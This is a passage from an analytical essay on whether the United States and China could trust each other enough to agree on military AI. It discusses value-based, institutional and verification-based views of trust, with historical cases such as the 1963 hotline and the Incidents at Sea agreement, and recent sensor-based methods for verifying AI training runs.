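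Risse makes a stronger claim. He expects democracies to read ambiguous behaviour as friendly when it comes from another democracy and as hostile when it comes from an autocracy, so the same act could raise trust in one state and lower it in another. This bias can be useful between democracies, because states that trust each other start to behave accordingly and so prove each other right, but it would also make a government slow to notice that a friend was cheating. Between democracies and autocracies the bias increases distrust, and Risse blames it for exaggerated Western fears in the Cold War and for some of the difficulty of agreeing on arms control.

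Experiments support part of this account. *Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace* (Tomz and Weeks, 2013) reports survey experiments in the United States and the United Kingdom, in which people were substantially less willing to support military strikes against a democracy than against an otherwise identical autocracy. This was mainly because they saw the democracy as less threatening and an attack on it as less moral. Expected harm to their own country and the risk of failure mattered much less. Rathbun, Parker and Pomeroy (2025) have since proposed that the effect is an artefact of ignoring race, and Tomz and Weeks have written a reply. If the critics are right, people may still give countries like their own the benefit of the doubt, but for some similarity other than their form of government.

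### Communities that no longer expect war

In the 1950s the political scientist Karl Deutsch called a group of people a "security community" if they had become so integrated that they could depend on settling their disputes peacefully. Adler and Barnett developed the idea for groups of sovereign states. Members of a mature security community leave their borders unfortified and leave each other out of their worst-case military plans. Adler and Barnett define trust as "believing despite uncertainty" and think it grows from years of experience with the other side.

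In this account, a shock such as a common threat or a new technology first gives states a reason to coordinate. Trade, meetings and joint organisations then increase contact between them, often around a powerful state that others want to join. Officials come to understand their problems in similar terms, and mutual trust and a common identity develop together. Before they trust each other, the states set up third parties to check whether everyone honours the agreements. Later they begin to share intelligence, and the monitoring bodies close or become less important.

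The case for the value-based view is weaker than it first seems. Adler and Barnett hold that a common identity cannot develop without a minimum of trust, so shared identity can deepen existing trust but is unlikely to be its original source. Similarity is also not enough. Arab nationalists proposed several organisations to turn the Arab states into a political community, and the proposals failed.

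It is also unclear which shared values would create trust. Liberal ideas may be especially good at linking societies, but Adler and Barnett insist that scholars must demonstrate this. They suggest that a shared ideology of economic development, like that of some Southeast Asian states, might also work. Risse thinks a similar community of autocracies is unlikely, because he finds no basis for mutual sympathy or trust in autocratic leaders' values. If Adler and Barnett are right, a joint project might gradually give the US and Chinese governments something in common, whereas on Risse's account they would have to rely on narrower self-interest.

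### A coalition of democracies and a "shared future"

In AI policy, the value-based view appears most clearly in proposals for a coalition of like-minded states. In *The Architecture of Trust*, Kucik and Botting (2026) want democracies to build a common system of chips, data centres, networks and standards. Members would design standards and security protocols together, spread manufacturing among trusted partners and jointly finance infrastructure at home and abroad. Kucik and Botting expect transparency and accountable institutions to make these countries willing to depend on each other.

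They admit that such trust is not inevitable. Governments fear relying on foreign infrastructure whether the owner is "friend or foe", and American and European regulations and industrial policies diverge. They would therefore let every member audit the systems it uses, change suppliers and leave. A supplier would then behave well partly out of self-interest, because its customers could go elsewhere. Countries are invited on the basis of shared values, and the right to audit and leave protects them if those values turn out not to be enough. The plan also offers little to anyone who wants an agreement with Beijing, since its purpose is to outcompete authoritarian states.

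China's appeal to values is wider. Han cites Beijing's proposed Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which calls for common security and "a community with a shared future for mankind". Han also welcomes the United Nations General Assembly's March 2024 resolution on safe and trustworthy AI. Governments of any kind can endorse goals like these, which helps when diplomats need a text that everyone will accept. But if every state belongs to the community, membership doesn't help predict which states will keep their promises. A coalition of democracies is more selective, but it excludes the government whose military AI most worries its members.

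Each side also suspects the other's talk of common values. Dong argues in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that the same words can describe a real risk or justify shutting out a competitor, and that outsiders struggle to tell which is intended. Beijing sees safety tests based on American companies' closed models as serving those companies' interests. Washington finds little reassurance in an open pledge of safety without outside verification, even if the pledge is sincere.

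### What American, Chinese and European documents share

Schmid, Pham and Ferl (2024), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, compared how China, the United States and the European Union write about AI. They started from the OECD's list of national AI policies and gathered documents that executive bodies had published between 2015 and 2023. They used other scholars' work to identify the most influential documents and kept 31, with eleven from China, eleven from the United States and nine from the European Union. Two researchers each coded half of them, looking for ideas about how people and AI should interact and for visions of what AI is for.

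All three powers presented AI as a tool that would improve people's lives, as a source of risks that experts could manage, and as a military capability. On the value-based view, this common ground should help them trust each other, but Schmid and colleagues found no sign that it did. The governments still regarded one another as competitors and possible threats. Their shared belief that AI brings military and economic advantage is a good reason for rivalry.

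They also agreed less about trustworthy AI than their language suggests. Chinese documents concentrated on technical flaws that make a system fragile or unpredictable. American documents relied on testing and on explanations that help operators understand a system's decisions, and some described AI as a member of a human-machine team. The European Union emphasized human oversight much more, including a person's ability to override the system. But its AI Act does not apply to systems that are exclusively for military use, so what it wrote about human oversight mainly concerned civilian products.

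The study is limited as evidence about trust between states. Schmid and colleagues focused mainly on trust in AI, and only six of their documents dealt specifically with military policy, four of them American. They read some of the Chinese texts in translation. Much of the material they quote to illustrate China's vision comes from a report by an institute at Tsinghua University, which may not reflect the views of the Chinese armed forces. A government can also profess values in a public strategy without holding them, so these documents show which values it wants others to associate with it.

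### Public trust in a rival

Opinion surveys are another way to test this view. *Public Trust in Global AI Governance Across Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2026) reports parallel surveys in the United States and China. People in both countries trusted their own government most and the rival's least, with the European Union, technology companies and research institutes in between. According to an earlier summary, *Public Trust Toward Global AI Governance in Geopolitical Rivals* (Li, 2025), the surveys asked about trust to lead global efforts to govern AI.

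Americans trusted the democratic European Union more than China, which fits the value-based view. Chinese respondents trusted the European Union more than the United States, which fits the view badly because the European Union is no closer to China's form of government. Rivalry between the United States and China explains both results more simply.

In other countries, trust also does not consistently follow type of government. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) reports whether people in 25 countries trust their own country, the European Union, the United States and China to regulate AI. Fewer than four in ten trusted the United States and about a quarter trusted China, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. However, people in Indonesia, South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria were more likely to trust China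 than the United States, according to The National (2025). All four countries hold competitive elections. People who liked a foreign power in general also tended to trust it on AI, so many answers may have had little to do with AI policy.

None of these surveys measures what governments believe. Officials have intelligence reports and years of dealings with their counterparts, while most citizens rely on the news. Respondents also answered a different question, since someone who doesn't want China to lead the governance of AI may still expect it to keep a treaty that serves its interests. Public opinion has more effect on which agreements a government can sign, because a leader who needs votes in a legislature will find it harder to defend a deal with a country that voters distrust. People may also learn whom to distrust from their leaders and media, in which case the surveys partly reflect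 the rivalry between the two governments.

Li also found that people who thought AI was good for society and favoured international cooperation placed more trust in nearly everyone, including the rival. He suggests that messages about shared benefits might narrow the gap. But the pattern could equally reflect a general readiness to trust, like the one Brian Rathbun sees in some leaders, which a new message may not change.

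### Whether rivals need shared values

Shared values seem to build the most trust between states that least need verification. France and the United States could probably agree on human control of nuclear weapons without inspecting each other's command posts, but neither expects the other to attack. An agreement between the United States and China would matter much more, and there the value-based view mostly predicts failure. Maoz and Russett assume that a democracy facing a non-democracy will abandon its norms of compromise if it fears the other side will exploit them. This may be too pessimistic, since illiberal governments have sometimes won a rival's trust through their actions.

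An essay in China-US Focus accepts that "strategic mutual trust" on AI is unrealistic for now and proposes cooperation without it. The two countries would exchange information about accidents, discuss the misuse of models and keep crisis channels open, and neither would have to adopt the other's values. These modest steps do not show that the same approach could support a limit on weapons.

Values can also change while a treaty is in force. Adler and Barnett warn that the forces that build a security community can also destroy it, because identities are not fixed. A state that accepted weak inspections because it trusted its partner's democracy would have little protection if that democracy decayed.

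Governments can agree on wording without sharing values. Two governments can sign the same declaration on "human control" when one means that an officer must approve each action and the other means only that an officer supervises the system and can intervene. Vague wording makes agreement easier, but it postpones the argument over meaning until someone alleges a violation, when each side has the most reason to read the words in its own favour.

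Defenders of the value-based view can reply that this only shows how much rivals need shared norms. Verification compares conduct with a rule, so the parties must first understand the rule in the same way. Inspectors can use a neutron detector to distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one, but they cannot use any instrument to determine whether twenty seconds is long enough for human judgement.

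The reply is right, but the minimum it establishes is small. Negotiators could specify how much time an officer must have, what information the officer must see and who may refuse an order, without agreeing on why these requirements matter. One government might want them because it believes machines should never decide to kill, and the other only because it fears losing control of its own missiles.

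## The view that trust follows from institutions and communication

Two governments that want human control of AI for different reasons can still agree on a rule and operate under it for years. On the institutional view, trust develops during those years because each government learns how the other behaves as their officials meet on fixed dates, exchange notices in an agreed form and take complaints to the same committee. The governments do not need shared values to begin, only enough overlap in their interests to hold a first meeting.

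Confidence-building measures are the usual method. Greedy states can also adopt them without giving up much, so supporters have to explain how the measures could produce trust. They can point to four mechanisms: information, repetition, procedure and personal ties.

Sharing information prevents some disputes between states. If a government gives advance notice of the date and size of a military exercise, its rival is less likely to mistake the exercise for preparations for war. The notice keeps a harmless event from lowering trust, although it does not show whether the government that gave it is security-seeking or greedy.

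Repeated interaction builds a record of kept promises. Suppose a security-seeking state keeps a notification rule in 95 years out of 100, allowing for mistakes, and a greedy state keeps it in 80. A government that starts with trust at 0.2 and then sees ten years of compliance should raise its trust to about 0.58, which is enough for cooperation in Kydd's single-round game. One violation in the eleventh year would lower it to about 0.26. If the rule is so easy to keep that both types of state would comply equally often, ten years of compliance should not change the government's trust.

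The two sides also need a procedure for raising apparent violations, because a single one can undo the trust built by a decade of good behaviour. A standing committee lets officials ask whether a ship's captain made a mistake before their governments decide that the other side is cheating.

Personal ties may help officials believe what the other side tells them. The political scientist Nicholas Wheeler argues in *Trusting Enemies* (2018) that leaders who meet face to face can form a bond that makes each more willing to believe that the other's peaceful gestures are sincere, as Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev did. Emanuel Adler, in a 1992 article on the origins of nuclear arms control, gave more weight to experts. He argued that a community of American strategists and scientists developed the idea of arms control, won over their own government and helped spread the idea to the Soviet Union.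 Experts usually stay in their jobs longer than leaders, but they cannot commit their governments.

### The Moscow-Washington hotline

In 1958, the strategist Thomas Schelling and the magazine editor Jess Gorkin proposed a direct link between the American and Soviet leaders. Negotiations stalled until the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 showed how much the leaders needed one, and the two governments signed an agreement in June 1963. Simon and Simon (2017) explain in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War* that the negotiators chose a teletype over a telephone because written messages gave leaders time to think and reduced the danger of outbursts and mistranslations.

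The American and Soviet leaders did not send a substantive message over the hotline until 5 June 1967, the first day of the Six-Day War between Israel and its Arab neighbours, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. By 10 June, President Lyndon Johnson and the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, had exchanged 19 messages, and the Americans had also used the line to resend a telegram between foreign ministers.

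Some of these messages cleared up dangerous misunderstandings. Soviet media had accused the United States of joining the fighting, and American complaints through ordinary diplomatic channels had achieved little. Johnson then told Kosygin over the hotline to check the facts, since "you know where our carriers are". Moscow asked its ships in the Mediterranean, which reported no American planes in action against Egypt, and the accusation disappeared from the Soviet media. Johnson could have sent the same message if it were false, but Kosygin could rely on it because the Soviet navy could check it.

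On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS Liberty. Johnson told Kosygin about the attack over the hotline, and Kosygin passed the information to Egypt and told Johnson he had done so. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, which reproduces a State Department account, credits the hotline with preventing a possible misunderstanding of American fleet movements during the war.

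Two days later Kosygin used the same machine to threaten Soviet action, "including military", if Israel did not stop fighting. The leaders exchanged six messages in just over three hours. Johnson made no counter-threat and assured Kosygin that Israel had accepted a ceasefire, and the crisis passed. Simon and Simon credit the Americans' calm response and consider the hotline a poor tool for negotiation. It was too fast for the rest of Soviet diplomacy to keep up. A KGB officer was told to find out informally how Washington would react to Soviet intervention, but his lunch with an American official came too late to affect events.

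Moscow also had not used the line in the three weeks before the war, when it might have helped prevent the fighting. Simon and Simon conclude that Soviet leaders saw the line as one diplomatic tool among many. The case is good evidence that a channel can reduce misreading, but much weaker evidence that it creates trust, since Kosygin issued an ultimatum on 10 June despite a cordial exchange on 8 June.

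### The Incidents at Sea agreement

The American and Soviet navies are a better example for the institutional view. As the Soviet fleet expanded in the 1960s, the two navies met more often and played what one American admiral called "games of chicken". *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*, an encyclopedia entry, records two serious collisions, in April 1970 and October 1971. Neither navy can have wanted to lose ships this way, so their shared interest in avoiding collisions was evidently not enough to prevent them.

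The United States proposed talks in 1968, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. Naval staff settled the text of the Incidents at Sea Agreement in two nine-day sessions, and the heads of the two navies signed it on 25 May 1972. The agreement set rules of behaviour for ships and aircraft on the high seas and required an annual meeting to review compliance.

Vice Admiral J. P. Weinel led the American side at the first review in May 1973. According to *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016), he told his delegation to take no interest in Soviet secrets and to be ready to admit that the Russians might be right. When the airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage, Weinel told Admiral Vladimir Alekseyev, for reasons he never understood, that the Americans had not finished searching it. Alekseyev spent the rest of the visit telling people how honest Weinel was. The meeting went well and led to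 a protocol extending the agreement to merchant ships. The story supports the idea that personal ties smooth negotiations, but because a false confession won Alekseyev's trust, it also shows how little such ties can prove.

The procedure faced a harder test after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In April 1980 the US Navy accused Soviet ships and aircraft of violating the agreement six times in eight days around the USS Harlan County, which was observing an exercise in the Barents Sea. Two more incidents followed. The head of the US Navy considered postponing that year's review, according to *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (Winkler, 2022). A Pentagon legal adviser objected that the review existed to deal with such complaints, and that a delay might let Moscow claim that Washington had breached the agreement. The Americans went to Moscow, discussed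 the incidents and declined the more lavish entertainment.

In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, and Soviet ships then harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage. The US commander in the Pacific recalled the American protest as "if the Incidents at Sea Agreement means anything, cut it out". The Soviets stopped, and at the agreement's next review they made a special effort to repair the damage. Earlier that year, Navy Secretary John Lehman had told reporters that American pilots, too, had changed how they approached Soviet bombers after Moscow objected.

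A book review published by Air University reports that incidents became much less frequent and less severe after 1972. Relations between the two countries were improving at the time, so the decline cannot be credited to the agreement alone. But better relations cannot explain why Soviet ships backed down in 1983, one of the worst years of the Cold War. The rules covered only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships off Crimea, in waters where the two sides disputed which rules applied. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea* puts the number of reportable American incidents with the Soviet, Russian and Chinese navies since 1972 at more than 300.

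The agreement probably lasted partly because each navy could see for itself how close the other's ships came, so neither had to admit inspectors. Captain Edward Melanson, a veteran of the American delegation, thought the Soviet navy also valued the agreement because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services. The annual meeting therefore gave Soviet admirals a new reason to keep the rules. American and Russian officers still met for the annual review in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea (U.S. Navy, 2018).

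### Unanswered calls between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have signed similar agreements with much worse results. *Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) lists a maritime safety agreement and a presidential phone link from 1998, a defence telephone link from 2008, two memoranda on military behaviour and notification from 2014, and a cybercrime hotline from 2016. Its account of what happened in crises includes one success.

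| Date | Crisis | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | Jiang Zemin refused President Clinton's call for several days |
| 2001 | An American surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided | China's foreign ministry took 12 hours to answer the US ambassador |
| 2016 | A Chinese vessel seized an American underwater drone | The crew acknowledged American radio messages, then ignored them |
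| Autumn 2020 | Beijing feared an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley reassured his counterpart over the defence link |
| 2022 | Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan | Milley and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin could not reach their counterparts |
| February 2023 | The United States shot down a Chinese balloon | Defence Minister Wei Fenghe refused Austin's call |

Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told Fortune (2023) that nothing was technically wrong with the equipment, and that the two countries value such calls differently. China's defence ministry justified the refusal in 2023 by arguing that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

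Freeman and McFarland give several reasons for this pattern. Chinese officials suspect that hotlines make American patrols near China seem legitimate and safe, like seat belts that encourage speeding. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2021), a Chinese defence spokesman said Washington should not ask for a hotline while building up its forces in the region. Chinese strategists also write about crises as chances to show resolve and gain leverage, which a quick reassuring call would waste. Finally, junior officers who talk to foreigners risk accusations of disloyalty, so nobody answers until the leadership has agreed on a response, which can take days.

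This record seriously weakens the case that repeated contact builds trust, because a quarter of a century of contact did not establish even the habit of answering the phone. China has often been willing to negotiate new channels after a crisis, but Freeman and McFarland think it uses these talks mainly to repair relations. American officials who took each agreement as a promise to talk in the next crisis were probably mistaken.

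The exception in 2020 suggests that a channel works when a state fears war. Beijing believed that an American attack might be close and wanted to hear that it was not. In 2023 it was angry and embarrassed but had no such fear. A channel that a state answers only when it fears war is still worth having, although one success is weak evidence for a general rule.

### Preventing accidents without trust

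Such channels can prevent an accident without changing what either side thinks of the other, although critics can conclude that they carry only non-binding talk and fail when governments need them most. If both sides fear the same accident, they can believe each other about it while believing each other about little else. Johnson and Kosygin remained rivals throughout June 1967, and Soviet ships stopped harassing the search vessels in 1983 even though neither navy had reason to think better of the other's government.

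China's complaint that hotlines encourage risk-taking is harder to answer, because it concerns accidents too. Suppose a hotline halves the chance that an encounter turns into a clash. If the American navy then feels safe enough to double the number of risky encounters, the expected number of clashes stays the same. The American and Soviet navies avoided this problem by agreeing on how their ships should behave, which made the encounters themselves less risky. Since a hotline alone does not restrain anyone, this is a good argument for combining channels with rules of behaviour. But Beijing may reject the rules for the same reason it distrusts the hotlines, since rules for close encounters imply that American ships may be there.

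AI would make the delays more dangerous. Baptista and Chen (2026), in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, report that American and Chinese experts warn that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave a government only minutes to decide whether its rival had attacked. A reply that takes days would come too late. Freeman and McFarland support a proposal by the risk researcher Christian Ruhl for a text-based link that lets a junior official acknowledge a message without formally answering it, so that the sender at least knows someone has read it.

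An incident channel would not by itself let the receiver judge whether a message is true. Kosygin could check what Washington said about American carriers by asking his own ships. A government told that its rival's software attacked a network by mistake has no comparable way to check, and the rival may not yet know why the software did it. The channel would therefore be more useful if the two sides agreed beforehand on what evidence to send with such a message.

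### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue

Rivals could work out such details in Track 2 talks before a crisis. The Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have held such talks on AI and security since October 2019. They had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Private foundations fund the talks, which may have helped them continue through a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of American president.

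Its most concrete products are parallel glossaries of AI terms, which the two teams wrote so that each could see what the other meant by a term without having to agree on a definition. The editors of the American one, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026. Its definition of "meaningful human control" requires operators to make informed and conscious decisions and to know enough about the target, weapon and context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon must also be properly designed and tested, and its operators properly trained. The 20-second approvals reported from Gaza would probably not meet this definition. However, the definition is not binding, since the American experts state that official policy overrides it.

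In September 2026 the dialogue produced proposals by an American and a Chinese participant, which Brookings published as *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026). Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems. He also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare systems, a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of meaningful human control. The work has gone slowly, since after nearly seven years the experts had parallel definitions of that term but no common one. Baptista and Chen report that neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals as of mid-September.

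Official agreements are difficult to trace to this dialogue. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the use of nuclear weapons in November 2024, five years after the talks began, so participants had plenty of time to spread the idea. But both governments had their own reasons to want it, and Jiang's 2026 proposal builds on the presidents' statement, so in this case officials also influenced experts. His hotline proposal appeared about two weeks before the governments agreed to set up an AI incident channel, which is too soon for a think-tank paper to have caused the agreement, though earlier rounds of the dialogue may have made the idea familiar.

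In *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a China Focus prize essay, Yaqi Li doubts that such work often reaches American policymakers. Li argues that the Americans who attend these dialogues and those who brief Congress on AI strategy work largely in separate professional circles, and that there is no mechanism for getting the glossary's definitions to the US standards agency. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but leaves their American counterparts unsure whether they are hearing an expert's opinion or an official message. An official message may be more useful for building trust between governments.

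The clearest example of Track 2 talks having an effect comes from outside AI. Freeman and McFarland partly credit unofficial contacts for Milley's successful call in 2020, because those contacts had passed Chinese fears on to the Pentagon. American officials therefore knew there was a misunderstanding and could correct it through the official channel.

### Safety research that rivals can share

Scientists can also build ties by working together. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) reports that American AI safety researchers have written more papers with colleagues in China since 2017 than with those in any other foreign country. Governments worry that such work could help a rival's weapons programmes. For instance, methods for making a model follow human preferences also make it more useful.

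Bucknall and colleagues consider four dangers of joint work. It might advance dangerous AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other secrets, or give the rival a chance to commit sabotage. They judge that researching verification methods and writing common safety protocols are less risky than sharing computing infrastructure or testing models jointly. They base these judgements on reasoning and do not try to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area.

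Protocols are relatively safe because they mostly record what both sides already know. Rivals could agree on what counts as an AI incident and what to report about it without exchanging any code. Those agreements would provide some of the terms an incident channel needs. Testing models is riskier because a test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon may itself contain sensitive information.

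Verification research usually aims to confirm a claim about a system, such as how much computing power was used to train it, and this need not make the system more capable. States can also restrict what a method reveals. The Open Skies Treaty let members fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. Joint development also helps because each side is more likely to believe readings from an instrument it helped build. American and Soviet scientists worked together on verification methods in the 1988 Joint Verification Experiment.

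A rival could still hide a back door in the shared tool and use it to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also acknowledge that hardware methods may require detailed knowledge of each side's chips, and that inspectors in a data centre would learn about its security.

These problems would be worse for a promise of human control, because neither military would show its command system to the other's engineers. Scientists could instead use a mock command post, which neither side uses, to develop a tool for checking officers' decisions. Each government would then have to decide whether a tool that worked on the mock-up would also work on its rival's real system.

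## The view that verification can stand in for trust

A government that could check its rival's real command system would have much less need to know what the rival wanted. Supporters of this view would put less effort into finding out whether a rival is greedy and more into making sure a greedy rival cannot get away with cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that if a state can count on spotting any cheating at once and responding to it, there is "no need for trust", even when its rival has aggressive aims.

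This would suit the United States and China, whose officials cannot rely on each other to answer a hotline. Another essay in War on the Rocks draws on a range of past agreements to argue that arms control is possible whether relations are tense or good. The idea also has some support in the AI industry. According to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Amodo supplies sensing hardware for research on such tools, so it has an interest in their success.

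### How checking lowers the trust a state needs

Inspections can be added to Kydd's one-round game. Without them, a security-seeking state loses 1 if it cooperates and the other side cheats, and it needs trust of at least 1/2 to cooperate. Suppose inspections give the state a probability *q* of detecting cheating in time to protect itself, in which case it ends up with 0. Its average loss from being cheated is then 1 − *q*. Cooperating yields an average of 2*t* − (1 − *t*)(1 − *q*), where *t* is the state's trust, and cheating still yields *t*, so cooperating is at least as good as cheating when *t* is at least (1 − *q*)/(2 − *q*).

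| Chance that checking averts the loss (*q*) | Trust needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.17 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 |

At *q* = 0.8 the state needs trust of only 1/6. If *q* were at least 0.75, two peaceful rivals that each see a one-in-five chance that the other is peaceful could cooperate without first playing a smaller round.

Checking can also make a greedy state prefer to comply. Suppose that a greedy state caught cheating gets 0, as it would if both sides had cheated. If *q* is the chance of being caught, cheating against a cooperative partner is worth 2(1 − *q*) on average. Complying is worth 1, so it is better once *q* exceeds 1/2. The greedy state must still think the other side likely enough to comply. If catching the other side's cheating also leaves the greedy state with 0, that chance must be at least one in four when *q* is 0.8. Good checks can therefore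 make a greedy state behave like a security-seeking one, which gives its rival less reason to care which type it is.

However, *q* is the chance that the state detects a violation, does so in time, and has a response that actually protects it. If each of these has a 90 per cent chance, *q* is about 0.73, and the state needs trust of about 0.21. A government with trust of 0.2 should then refuse, even though its inspectors catch 90 per cent of violations.

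Coe and Vaynman argue that a state can accept an agreement even if it would respond to cheating slowly and badly, provided that monitoring is perfect and reveals nothing else of military value. Their reason is that without the agreement, its rival would have armed anyway and the state would have responded just as badly. They report similar results when both sides can arm. But a state that has dismantled some of its own weapons under the agreement may have to respond from a weaker position than if it had never signed, which is the loss that states fear in Kydd's game.

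### What inspectors could check about a large training run

Most work on verifying AI agreements concerns the training of large models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Mauricio Baker and colleagues write that inspectors must confirm both that the declared uses of computing power follow the rules and that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

Chips are the simplest place to start. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart explain in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. New chips could instead report their own location by measuring how long signals take to reach servers around the world, though a state that extracted a chip's secret key could fake its location. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory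 to searching for secret data centres, because so few companies make chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines and that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips.

Inspectors would next need to know what the chips had been doing. In compute accounting, the operator keeps a record of every job. Inspectors re-run a sample of these jobs in a data centre that both sides trust and check whether the results match. They then add up the chip-hours that the verified jobs used. If too few hours remain for a forbidden training run, the operator has shown that it did not carry one out. Inspectors could also make large training runs physically difficult by limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The slow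 link could carry text to users but not the much larger updates that training across many groups requires.

Baker and colleagues combine such methods in six layers. Three are technical:

- security features built into the chips, which could log what each chip does;
- network taps, which intercept the data passing between chips;
- sensors outside the chips, which measure physical quantities such as power use.

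The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence, which all depend on people. Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if fully built, could verify compliance by itself. If six layers each had an even chance of catching a violation and worked independently, one violation in 64 would escape them all. But a government that controls the building, the staff and the supply of chips might defeat several layers at once, so violations would probably escape more often than that.

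Verification methods that rely on people are more familiar than the technical ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 methods and finds precedents for many of them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects with their help, and has paid out more than 2 billion dollars since 2010. The US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher suggests placing auditors inside AI companies in a similar way. Both programmes operate under American courts, however. An engineer who reported a secret military project to foreigners would risk far more than a whistleblower in the US programme, so Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

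Scher and Thiergart's report, Baker and colleagues' report and later tests give a fairly clear picture of how ready the main methods are.

| Method | What it could show | Readiness in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | That declared chips stay where they are | Usable now, if the host allows access |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and false declarations | Usable now, but success depends on how loyal the participants are |
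| Satellites and other intelligence | Undeclared sites | Usable now, but unreliable for small or concealed sites |
| Power and current sensors | Whether chips are training a model | Tested on single chips and in simulations |
| Re-running declared jobs | Whether the operator's records are true | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Network taps | Whether traffic between chips fits the declared work | Needs suitable devices and better analysis |
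| Security features in chips | A detailed record of each chip's work | Unsolved security problems, and some chips may need replacing |

Scher and Thiergart think that most technical methods need years of research, but that physical access can often substitute for them. A state that wants verification soon could therefore start with inspectors, if its rival agreed to admit them.

### The sensor tests of 2026

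Progress since those reports has been most visible in sensors. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 chip and recorded the signal in five-second samples while the chip ran 17 language models and 25 other tasks. Their software sorted the samples into training, inference (using a trained model) and work unrelated to AI, with 97 per cent accuracy on models that were new to it.

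Gargiulo and Kulp then disguised training as inference in four ways. Software developed without examples of the disguise being tested still detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of them. Under the fourth, it detected between 48 and 88 per cent, depending on the model, until they added a rule that raised the figure to at least 98 per cent. They designed that rule after seeing how the disguise worked, so a state with a new disguise might evade detection more often. The disguises also slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent.

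Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a chip's supply current while it did only its declared work, then flagged anything that looked different. He therefore did not have to anticipate how forbidden training might be disguised. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of samples of forbidden training. When he hid 188 short episodes of training in declared work, it detected all of them, usually within about three seconds.

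The method depends heavily on the original recording. If the recording leaves out some of the declared work, the system usually raises constant alarms, so the inspectors know that something is wrong. If the operator secretly trains a model while the inspectors make the recording, the system can learn to treat training as permitted and raise no alarm, so the absence of alarms is not enough to show that a rival is complying. Kimpson therefore recommends that inspectors witness the recording and regularly test the system with forbidden work that closely resembles the permitted kind.

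False alarms are another problem. In Coe and Vaynman's model, monitors may miss cheating but never report it by mistake. Kimpson's system raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work on a single chip. At that rate, 10,000 chips with a sensor each would produce more than a thousand false alarms an hour. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate, and engineers could make the system less sensitive. But inspectors would still need a way to resolve alarms without accusing anyone. Even a correct alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which could be an innocent change of plan.

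A meter on a building's power supply would need much less access. Training alternates between calculation and communication about once a second, so a large run makes the building's power use rise and fall rhythmically. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this rhythm in simulated data and detected at least 96 per cent of training when the operator did not try to hide it. The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day they caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to reach the same result. No one has yet shown that the method works in a real data centre.

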